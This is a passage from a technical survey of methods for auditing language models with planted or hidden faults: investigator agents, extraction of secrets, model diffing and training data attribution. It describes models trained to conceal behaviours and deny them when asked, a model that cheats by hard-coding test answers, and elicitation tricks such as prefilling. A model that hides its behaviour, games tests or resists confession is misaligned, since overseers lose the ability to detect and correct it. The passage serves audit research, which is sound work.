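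The researchers trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had behaved this way. They then trained every model not to confess. One method was SFT on transcripts with the confessions edited out. The other was Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad answers rather than pairs, and so could penalise the confessions themselves. Models trained with KTO confessed less.

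The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran each combination of target and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | Access | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text completion, with a helper model | black-box | 58.0% |
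| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | black-box | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The helper model wrote many varied prompts for a tool, ran them all and returned the results together. The gap between the rows with and without a helper is striking because both use the same underlying tool.

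The white-box tools' results depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. On average, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on document-trained models with SFT against confession. They made almost no difference on demonstration-trained models with the same SFT, and lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points on models trained with KTO. Activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and steering with a direction derived from confessions did best, while SAEs gave little benefit overall.

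Black-box tools performed better, but part of their lead probably also comes from how the faults were planted. Plain-text completion succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on the document-trained models, which had learned their behaviour from the same kind of text the tool makes them write. On the hardest models, which were trained with both demonstrations and KTO, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

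### Why good evidence did not always help

Some tools produced informative output on their own but did little to help the investigator agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and attribute it to several patterns in the agent's behaviour.

The agent often didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion without a helper, it never called that tool. Other tools distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they hadn't engaged in, and the agent then spent its effort on these false leads. Agents that read the Petri transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone.

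The agent also failed to turn clues into hypotheses. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. Its SAE features included one for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, a strong hint to someone who already suspects the behaviour. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Agents could also misread black-box clues. Another model became steadily more excitable during a conversation, and agents classed the behaviour as sycophancy even though the transcript summaries described the escalation directly.

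SAEs did help with one document-trained model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent exposed the scepticism in 1 run out of 16. SAE features about AI governance led it to ask about specific policies, and it succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used a helper.

No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. The SAE and the oracle read activations on 50 general prompts, probably none of which would trigger the behaviour. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent thought to compare how the model treated staff of different companies. With the helper, this succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one.

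A more capable investigator would presumably use all these tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the need for helpers to shrink. That could favour white-box tools, because their raw output is longer and noisier. The researchers had to filter the SAE and oracle readings in several stages before an agent could use them.

### Extracting secrets

A simpler task is to extract a secret of a known kind. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word. The Secret Side Constraint model follows an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in three sentences. The User Gender model answers as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model, acting as auditor, had to guess the secret from a single exchange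 and the output of one tool.

One of the white-box tools was the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an activation from a middle layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last layer's activation into scores for every token. The result is a list of the tokens that would score highest if the network stopped computing at layer $\ell$. The auditor received the top tokens in one condition and the most distinctive SAE features in another.

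On ordinary questions, these readings raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. Readings from the original model, which had no planted secret, generally did not, so the signal came from the planted knowledge. Lists of words worked better than descriptions of SAE features, perhaps because the secrets were single words or short instructions.

The harder test used questions that asked for the secret outright. Black-box methods worked best for the hidden instruction and the user's gender. Prefilling the answer, or having the model write the user's turn, raised success rates above 90 per cent. White-box tools also did better than the exchange alone in both settings, but by less. No method worked well for Taboo, because training had suppressed the English word. Prefilling worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

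Cywiński and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the weaker white-box results. A model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, so on many of these questions the secret is not in the activations.

The auditor also started with a large advantage. For the gender model, it knew the secret was the user's gender and had only two options to choose from. A later experiment on the same kind of model shows how much this helped.

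### Comparing a model before and after

Developers often have a copy of the model from before the fault appeared, as the tutor's developers do. They can compare this copy with the faulty model using model diffing, a group of methods that describe how two models differ and need no hypothesis about the fault.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two methods of finding differences between models, both of which use only the models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, and software groups these differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis. The second feeds the replies to a separate "reader" model with an SAE and looks for features that are active more often on one model's text. Because it applies interpretability tools only to the reader's internals,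 it is still a black-box method for the models being compared.

They judged each hypothesis $h$ on 500 new prompts by two numbers. Its frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears in either reply, and its accuracy is the share of those on which the hypothesis names the right model:

$$f(h) = \frac{n_{\text{right}} + n_{\text{wrong}}}{n}, \qquad \text{acc}(h) = \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n_{\text{right}} + n_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

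A hypothesis about a rare fault can have high accuracy but low frequency. For example, the hypothesis that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 per cent of prompts.

The methods were about equally accurate overall, but the language model's hypotheses were easier to use. For example, it reported that a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite organised information in tables, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. The share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. Only the language model detected that the financial-advice model's replies had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

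Neither method found the planted behaviour in the User Gender model. They instead picked up side effects of the training, such as shorter replies and repetitive text. Few of the prompts were suited to bringing out the model's assumption about gender, and Kempf and colleagues found that its outputs on this dataset never stated it. Auditors who already knew to ask about gender had identified the assumption more than 90 per cent of the time. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it here.

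Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give the most impressive result for internals. They ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same 10,000 passages of random web text and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five token positions:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\right).$$

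This is the difference-of-means calculation again, but it compares different models on the same text. The researchers used the logit lens and a related tool called Patchscope to look up which words the resulting vector favoured. They also added the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write.

The vector revealed the planted behaviour even though the web passages were unrelated to it. One model had learned false facts about baking. When it was steered with its vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes. Another model had learned a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, and its vector gave more weight to words such as "cat" and "kitty".

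An agent based on GPT-5 received these readings and could ask both models five questions. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91 per cent of 33 models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no readings did so for 39 per cent. When the agents had to identify specific details, they succeeded for 30 and 1 per cent of the models respectively. With the readings but no questions, the first agent identified the broad subject for 82 per cent.

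*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports similar success with a more elaborate white-box method. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, so that features specific to one model show what training changed. The new version reserves part of its dictionary for such features. It found a relevant feature in all 10 models tested, while the next-best crosscoder did so in 6. The 10 included the same types of model (secret words, false facts, emergent misalignment and learning from number sequences) that Minder and colleagues had shown to be easy to read.

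### How realistic planted faults are

Minder and colleagues present their result as a warning. They found few or no traces when they applied the method to models that had gone through broad chat training. But they could still identify a planted fault when they compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model from before chat training, so a narrow batch of training at the end had masked the much larger change from chat training.

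They suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a network can lower its loss by representing "cake" on every input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's activation on the same input. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse, but predictions of ordinary text improved in two of the three models, as expected if the vector mostly reflects overfitting.

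The proposed remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the planted subject weakened the traces considerably, and at one to one, no agent averaged above the grade for naming the broad subject. Some models also learned the planted facts less well, most noticeably a small Llama model. If the tutor's praise came from one batch in 32, the rest of the update would have diluted it far more than either of these mixtures.

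This affects how to interpret the earlier results. Cywiński and colleagues say that white-box tools were unrealistically effective on the Taboo model in a first draft of their study because the training data did not include unrelated conversations. When they added ten times as many unrelated examples, the advantage disappeared. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped on models trained only on documents about the behaviour, but not on models trained on conversations, half of which were ordinary. This fits the same pattern, but it is only suggestive because the models also differed in other ways.

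Planted faults do not always favour white-box tools. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that results depend strongly on how researchers train the fault in. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of its models and found that the logit lens revealed more about the planted quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Crude training can therefore damage a model enough to make its activations harder to read. It can also hinder black-box investigators. *Pando* (2026) plants decision rules, such as when to buy a car, to test what white-box tools reveal beyond a transcript. Wang and colleagues show that some of its models, trained to answer only yes or no, give no reasons even when asked.

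Wang and colleagues also dispute the remedy of mixing in general chat data. They planted demographic biases in medical models, such as a tendency to give Asian patients lower doses. Mixing made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons, partly because the reasoning picked up the chat data's frequent use of bullet points. The activations showed almost no readable trace even without mixing, so there was little for it to remove. Wang's group trained on answers to varied medical questions, while the other group trained on thousands of documents about a single subject, so both may be right about their own case.

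As an alternative, Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over SFT, followed by moving the weights part of the way back to the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}.$$

In the example, the bias stayed at full strength at $q = 0.8$. The model's medical accuracy recovered as $q$ fell, but at $q = 0.6$ the bias was too weak to count as planted.

They then had an agent audit 163 of these models. White-box tools improved its results for the racial bias, but steering towards honesty worsened them for the age bias. The best predictor of success with black-box tools was how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). More realistic training had no consistent effect on the results. Activations revealed more in race-biased models with better medical accuracy, but less in gender-biased models with better chat quality. The evidence is correlational,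 but it suggests that a simple correction is unlikely to convert scores on planted faults into scores on real ones.

Some planted faults may not be the steady goals they are meant to represent. According to *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), narrowly fine-tuned models, including those used to study emergent misalignment, contradict themselves when researchers sample their answers repeatedly, while leading commercial models are much more consistent. A method that finds the fault in such a model may therefore not be able to find a goal that a model pursues steadily.

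### A fault that nobody planted

One way around the problem is to use a fault that arose in a developer's own training but whose correct diagnosis is known. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese open models, which often refuse to answer or give false answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they do contain the information. The researchers wrote 90 questions, compiled over 1,500 facts that a good answer might contain, and counted how many of those facts each method elicited from two Qwen models.

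For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the most effective methods were black-box: plain-text completion from a prompt that introduced an "unbiased AI" in contrast to a censored one, and filling the context with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions. Both also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. For the smaller model, further training on honest answers to unrelated questions worked best. Over ten attempts per question, it raised the share of facts the model revealed from 26 to 73 per cent. Having the model write the user's turn, which had scored above 90 per cent on two planted secrets, made both models less honest than asking them normally.

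Detecting the false answers was easier than preventing them. When the researchers showed each model its own reply as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate, the model came close to the accuracy of an uncensored model doing the same job. Linear probes did nearly as well on the smaller model and somewhat worse on the larger one, using a fraction of the computation. The researchers had trained the probes on pairs of identical statements about unrelated subjects, one placed after an instruction to be accurate and the other after an instruction to be inaccurate. When asked directly to confess, the smaller model did so more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

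Casademunt and colleagues also tried an SAE, after removing references to China from the feature descriptions so that it could not work as a keyword search. A few features seemed to add information, but most only tracked the words in the text. The test is easier than ordinary debugging in one respect, because everyone involved knew from the start which subjects the models had learned to avoid.

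## Tracing a known fault to training examples: influence functions, judges and probes

The maths tutor's developers could find the bad batch in five retrainings because they had only 32 batches to search. A preference dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of examples, too many to retrain a model once for each. Training data attribution instead gives every example a score, using an influence function, an LLM judge or a probe. Developers then remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain once or twice to see whether the fault goes away.

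### The influence function

Suppose a model has trained on $n$ examples, and its weights $\theta^*$ minimise the average loss

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

To find out what one example $z$ contributes, change its weight in the average by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and follow the minimum as it moves. At the new minimum $\theta(\varepsilon)$ the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\nabla L(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

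Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how the average loss curves. Removing $z$ altogether corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1$. If the minimum keeps moving at its initial rate all the way there, the shift in the weights is

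$$\theta_{\text{without } z} - \theta^* \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

The gradient measures how hard the example pulls on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into the distance the weights move, which is larger in directions where the average loss is nearly flat. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) gives the full derivation.

The simplest case is the mean of three numbers, such as 1, 2 and 9, with the loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$ for each number $x$. The $\theta$ that minimises the average loss is the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the number 9 is $4 - 9 = -5$, so the formula predicts that removing 9 will shift the mean by $-5/3$, or about $-1.67$. The true shift is $-2.5$, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

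The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because each further cut in the 9's weight moves the average more than the last, and the formula doesn't account for this. For a mean, the true shift is always $n/(n-1)$ times the estimate, a factor of 1.5 for three numbers but only about 1.001 for a thousand. The formula also ranks the numbers correctly, which is mostly what developers need if they only want a list of suspect training examples. It gives $+1$ for removing the 1 and about $+0.67$ for removing the 2, against true shifts of $+1.5$ and $+1$.

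They also care about behaviour rather than weights. Let $m(\theta)$ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability that the tutor opens with "Great thinking!" after a wrong answer. By the chain rule, removing $z$ changes it by roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

The training dialogues with the most negative values are the suspects, since removing them should reduce the praise most.

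### Approximations for large models

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store or invert. The formula also assumes that the weights are at a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. But *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train language models to convergence, and that the loss often has flat or downward-curving directions. The usual fixes make the matrix invertible, but the result no longer estimates exactly the effect of removing the example and retraining.

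The best-known approximation, EK-FAC, simplifies the Hessian in stages. It replaces it with a matrix that leaves out the network's own curvature and so has no downward-curving directions. It also ignores interactions between layers. For each layer it then uses the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, $A$ for the layer's inputs and $S$ for the gradients at its outputs, because the inverse is easy to compute:

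$$(A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}.$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block would have about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ have about 17 million each. The last stage keeps the axes this product defines but corrects the curvature along each one.

Hong and colleagues found that better approximations consistently gave better influence scores in small networks that classified handwritten digits. Leaving out the final correction caused most of the error. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the same correction in language models, so the digit result may not carry over. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) first applied EK-FAC influence functions to models with at least 810 million parameters, but it did not settle how accurate the scores were, because it compared its estimates with a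 theoretical stand-in for retraining rather than with retrained models.

*LESS* (2024) scores training examples without using the Hessian. Developers first train the model briefly on a random 5 per cent of the data using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. At several checkpoints, they compute the gradient for each training example and for a few examples of the target behaviour, and compress these gradients by random projection. According to the summary in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025), a training example's score is the cosine similarity between its gradient and the target behaviour's gradient, accumulated over the checkpoints. An example scores highly if a training step on it would move the weights in the same direction as a step on the target behaviour.

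Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the Hessian in a more expensive way. They treat training as a long sequence of updates, $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, w)$, where $w$ holds a weight for every training example, and differentiate the final measurement $f$ backwards through all of them:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w} = \sum_t \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}.$$

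MAGIC gives the exact derivative for the actual training run, whether or not that run reached a minimum. To test it, researchers removed random 1 per cent subsets of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and retrained with the same starting weights and data order. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97. EK-FAC and TRAK, another gradient method, did no better than guessing. MAGIC was less accurate when the researchers removed 20 per cent of the data, because its estimate is still a straight-line extrapolation.

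Each measurement costs three to five times as much as the training run, which may be acceptable to someone tracing one known fault. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) note that a single backward pass can handle any weighted sum of measurements, and they use this to approximate separate scores for many queries with fewer passes. The tutor's developers would need only one sum, the praise averaged over a few hundred wrong answers. One pass would score every dialogue and, at the prices for the larger Olmo 3 model, would cost roughly $54,000 to $90,000, no more than the cost of five retrainings.

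MAGIC has not been tested quite like this, though. Ilyas and Engstrom's largest model had 2 billion parameters, and they removed examples at random. Developers repairing a fault remove examples that all push the model the same way. This changes the model more than removing the same number at random, and could make the extrapolation less accurate.

### Harmful content and harmful effects

An LLM judge or a safety classifier assesses the text of a training example. It can identify a toxic reply, but it cannot show how training on that reply would change a particular model. An influence function estimates that change without using a definition of toxicity. The two methods can flag different examples, and recent tests suggest that the better choice depends on how different the examples that cause the fault look from the rest.

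Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. In one task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary chats, trained models on the mixture, and checked how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe look-alikes, such as refusals of toxic requests. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01 or less. Activation similarity compares a model's activations on training examples with those on known unsafe ones. This method and the two gradient methods used Llama 3.1 8B.

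| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Activation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |

The look-alikes hardly affected the classifiers, but the methods that use the model's internals misclassified many refusals as the harmful replies they resembled. This is a serious weakness for debugging safety training, because the data contains many refusals. EK-FAC required too much computation for the 8-billion-parameter model, and on a 1-billion-parameter Llama its score fell from 0.609 to 0.334.

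Gradient methods did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the supporting texts, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that matching words would not be enough to find them. In a small model, Pythia 1B, the gradient method LESS put half of the relevant texts in its top 50, compared with 38 per cent for activation similarity and 31 per cent for keyword search. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the best gradient method and activation similarity tied at about 63 per cent. No method came first on every task in the benchmark.

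In the toxicity task, a method scores well if it finds examples labelled unsafe, whether or not those examples changed the model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested directly how training examples affected a model. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and it became emergently misaligned, giving harmful answers to about 45 per cent of their test questions. They then removed a fifth of the data, chosen by different methods, and retrained 12 times for each method.

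Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the rate. Removing the fifth that EK-FAC ranked as most influential lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. Removing the examples that WildGuard scored as most harmful made no significant difference. An LLM judge that scored the advice for properties such as wrongness and overconfidence also ranked the examples less effectively than EK-FAC.

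Every example in that dataset was bad advice, so a classifier of harmful text had little basis for telling them apart. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC, and filtering with it changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with EK-FAC did. So a judge is a sensible first choice when the cause is likely to be visible in the text, as with the tutor's praise. Gradient-based methods seem to add most when all the candidates look equally bad.

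Even there the gain was modest, since a model trained without the most influential fifth was still badly misaligned. The rankings also depended on the model. Scores from different training seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, but scores from different models often correlated weakly, and on some datasets negatively. A list of suspect examples from one model may therefore not help much in debugging its successor.

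High-scoring examples can also be hard to interpret. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a full training set and another on the same set without any of the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or supported a certain fact. They then picked test items that only the model trained on the full set got right, and checked whether influence functions traced those items to the removed sentences. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or the fact.

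Some of these may be errors. Others may be real indirect causes, because language models can learn a rare construction from related ones. A developer can't easily tell which are which by reading the list, and has to retrain the model to find out.

### A fault from OLMo 2's preference training

Most of these tests used faults that researchers had planted, but Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied one that arose by itself in OLMo 2 7B, the predecessor of Olmo 3. After SFT, the model refused a request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request, but it complied in 95 of 100 attempts when the request ended with a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The SFT model never complied, even with the added instruction. The fault was stronger in OLMo 2 32B.

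The suspected source of the fault was a set of 378,000 preference pairs. The Allen Institute had made them by sampling replies from a pool of 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade the replies. The highest-graded reply became the accepted one, and a random other reply became the rejected one.

Xiao and Aranguri described both the fault and the training pairs as differences between activations. For a prompt $x$ on which the two checkpoints behave differently, they ran both replies through the SFT model and averaged its activations over each reply. The behaviour difference vector is

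$$b = \bar h(x, y^{\text{DPO}}) - \bar h(x, y^{\text{SFT}}).$$

They averaged this vector over 150 prompts to get a single direction $p$, which they call the probe. For each training pair they computed a datapoint difference vector in the same way, from the accepted reply $y^+$ and the rejected reply $y^-$:

$$d = \bar h(x, y^+) - \bar h(x, y^-).$$

The score of a pair is the cosine similarity between the two directions,

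$$\cos(p, d) = \frac{p \cdot d}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}.$$

Suppose the activations had only two dimensions, the first tracking compliance with harmful requests and the second tracking length. Two prompts give behaviour vectors of (4, 1) and (2, −1), so the probe is their average, (3, 0). In one training pair, the accepted reply complies and is slightly longer, with activations of (3, 2) against (1, 1) for the rejected reply. The difference is (2, 1), and its cosine with the probe is about 0.89. A pair that differs only in length, with a difference of (0, 2), scores 0. If the accepted reply refuses and the rejected one complies, giving a difference of (−2, 0), the pair scores −1.

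The actual ranking put harmful or explicit requests at the top, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, where the accepted reply had complied and the rejected one had refused. Steering the SFT model with the probe also made it comply more often, but almost only when the request included a formatting instruction. So the direction captured the fault's unusual dependence on formatting instructions as well as the harmfulness of the requests.

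For comparison, the researchers ranked the pairs with a version of LESS adapted to DPO and with a GPT-5-mini judge that scored each reply's toxicity. They removed the top-ranked pairs, repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint, and measured harmful replies to 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction.

| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
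| Remove the probe's top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap accepted and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | 84% |

At a filter size of 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, the probe did better than the judge and the gradient method. At 3,000 pairs, the smallest filter size, both did better than the probe. Filtering did not noticeably affect scores on tests of mathematics and instruction following, but it slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. Swapping the labels also slightly lowered the maths score.

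The 84 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the others. If the 20 models had contributed equally, removing every pair that involved any of the four chosen models would have deleted more than a third of the dataset. The four models were also chosen using a variant of the probe that compares each pair with each of the 150 behaviour vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity. The standard probe, the judge and this variant each gave a different set of four.

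### How fair the comparison was

Ranking the full dataset with the finished probe took about 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost $30. The gradient method took 128 hours and cost $320, and the judge cost $500 in fees. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe, a process that began with behavioural testing.

To find their 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests. They sampled 100 replies to each from both checkpoints, with and without a formatting instruction, and had GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million replies. Judging the training pairs required about 756,000. At the same price per reply, the search would have cost over $2,000, though many of the replies were probably short refusals that cost less to score. A smaller search might have been enough. The probe and the gradient method both used the 150 prompts, but judging did not require them, so it may well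 have been the cheapest of the three methods overall for a single fault. The probe's cost advantage would be greater for developers who already had the contrasting replies from an evaluation, or who wanted to rank a much larger dataset.

The judge may also have been weaker than it needed to be. Its main prompt covered only toxicity, although the fault appeared only when a formatting instruction was present. The researchers also tried a prompt that covered both and included examples, but it worked no better, which partly answers this criticism. But neither prompt presented the two replies in a pair side by side or included a question about what a model would learn from preferring one to the other.

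The comparison covers one behaviour in one dataset, and nearly all of its test prompts have the same form. Trends were similar in a check with more varied formatting instructions, but it used only 10 prompts. The researchers work at an interpretability company and were testing their own method against baselines they had set up themselves. They reported the filter size at which their method did worse, and the data and checkpoints are public, so others can try a better judge. For now, the result is good evidence that a probe can find the examples responsible for a behaviour in real training data, but weaker evidence that it does so better than a well-designed black-box method.

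### Influence on a concept

A probe and an influence function look like unrelated tools, but Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show that one is a rough approximation of the other. Their starting point is a weakness of ordinary influence functions. If the query is one particular harmful reply, the gradient reflects everything in it, including its vocabulary and subject. They therefore replace the loss on that reply with the activation of a concept,

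$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x;\theta),$$

where $a$ is the activation at some layer and $v$ is a direction for the concept, such as a linear probe or an SAE feature. The influence formula then estimates how each training example affects the concept.

Ignore the Hessian, and the effect of a small training step on example $z$ is proportional to $-\nabla_\theta f_v(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z)$. Both gradients pass through the activations at the chosen layer, so this equals

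$$-\,v^\top M\, \nabla_a L(z),$$

where $M$ describes how a change in the weights that alters the activations on $z$ also alters them on $x$. Setting $M$ to the identity matrix leaves $-v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$, which measures whether the example pushes the activations along $v$. This push points roughly from the reply $y'$ that the model would have written to the training reply $y$, which gives the approximation

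$$v \cdot \big[a(x_z, y) - a(x_z, y')\big].$$

This is the projection difference from earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Xiao and Aranguri's score for DPO pairs has nearly the same form, with the rejected reply in place of the model's own. Dropping the second term leaves a plain projection, called the vector filter. It takes less compute because the model doesn't have to write its own reply to every training prompt, but it also gives high scores to text that the model learns little from because it would have written it anyway.

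Each step discards information, which matters more for some datasets than others. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned, then filtered the data by each score and retrained. Concept Influence worked best on all four. The projections, which take less compute, did well when the training data resembled the test questions. They became unreliable on mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

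Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference, 1,161 with ordinary influence functions and 1,170 with Concept Influence. The concept by itself therefore saves no time, but it does make the results easier to understand. For a test reply about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups of training data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence pointed to groups about criminality and conspiracy theories.

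The researchers also tried real data, the OpenAssistant collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score on a test of conversation from 38 to 67, and its score for "evil" replies from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent that the vector filter rated safest gave the same conversation score, 67, and an evil score of 0.8. The method that needed the least computation did best on the most realistic test, though the fault was very small even before filtering. The retraining experiments on the four misaligned datasets compared Concept Influence with other white-box scores rather than with an LLM judge. Since half of each dataset was harmless, a judge might have done well there, as WildGuard did on the mixture of good and bad career advice.

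### What a ranking does not explain

An attribution method will rank some training example as the most influential for any behaviour, even a behaviour that no small group of examples caused. A plausible example at the top of the list is therefore weak evidence about the cause.

The OLMo 2 ranking shows the problem. Its highest-scoring pair, with a cosine of 0.59, trained the model to comply with a crude request, and its lowest, at −0.63, trained it to refuse an abusive one. If DPO had instead made the model refuse more, a developer could have started from the bottom of the same list and found equally convincing examples to explain that change.

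Xiao and Aranguri again found training examples that opposed the learned behaviour when they grouped random user prompts by the training pairs they most resembled. Two groups consisted of harmful requests that the model had begun to obey after DPO. In the training pairs related to one group, the preferred response was to comply, but in those related to the other it was to refuse, so the model had learned the opposite of what the second set was meant to teach.

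A ranking can't explain why the opposing examples were outweighed, partly because it doesn't show totals. If ten pairs each push a behaviour up by one unit and nine each push it down by one, the behaviour rises. If nine push it up and ten push it down, it falls, but the top and bottom of the list look the same. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the difference vector, so a pair with a faint contrast can score as highly as one with a strong contrast. The effects don't have to be additive either, and Paulo and colleagues note that influence scores don't show how different kinds of examples interact.

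Retraining provides better evidence, but its results also need careful interpretation. Swapping the labels in 30,000 pairs turns many examples of compliance into examples of refusal, which would probably make a model refuse more often whatever had caused the fault. Filtering is a cleaner test because it only removes examples. The 63 per cent reduction after filtering shows that the removed pairs contributed to the fault. It doesn't explain why the remaining pairs had failed to prevent the fault, or why a word limit made such a difference. Some faults also persist after every suspicious example is removed.

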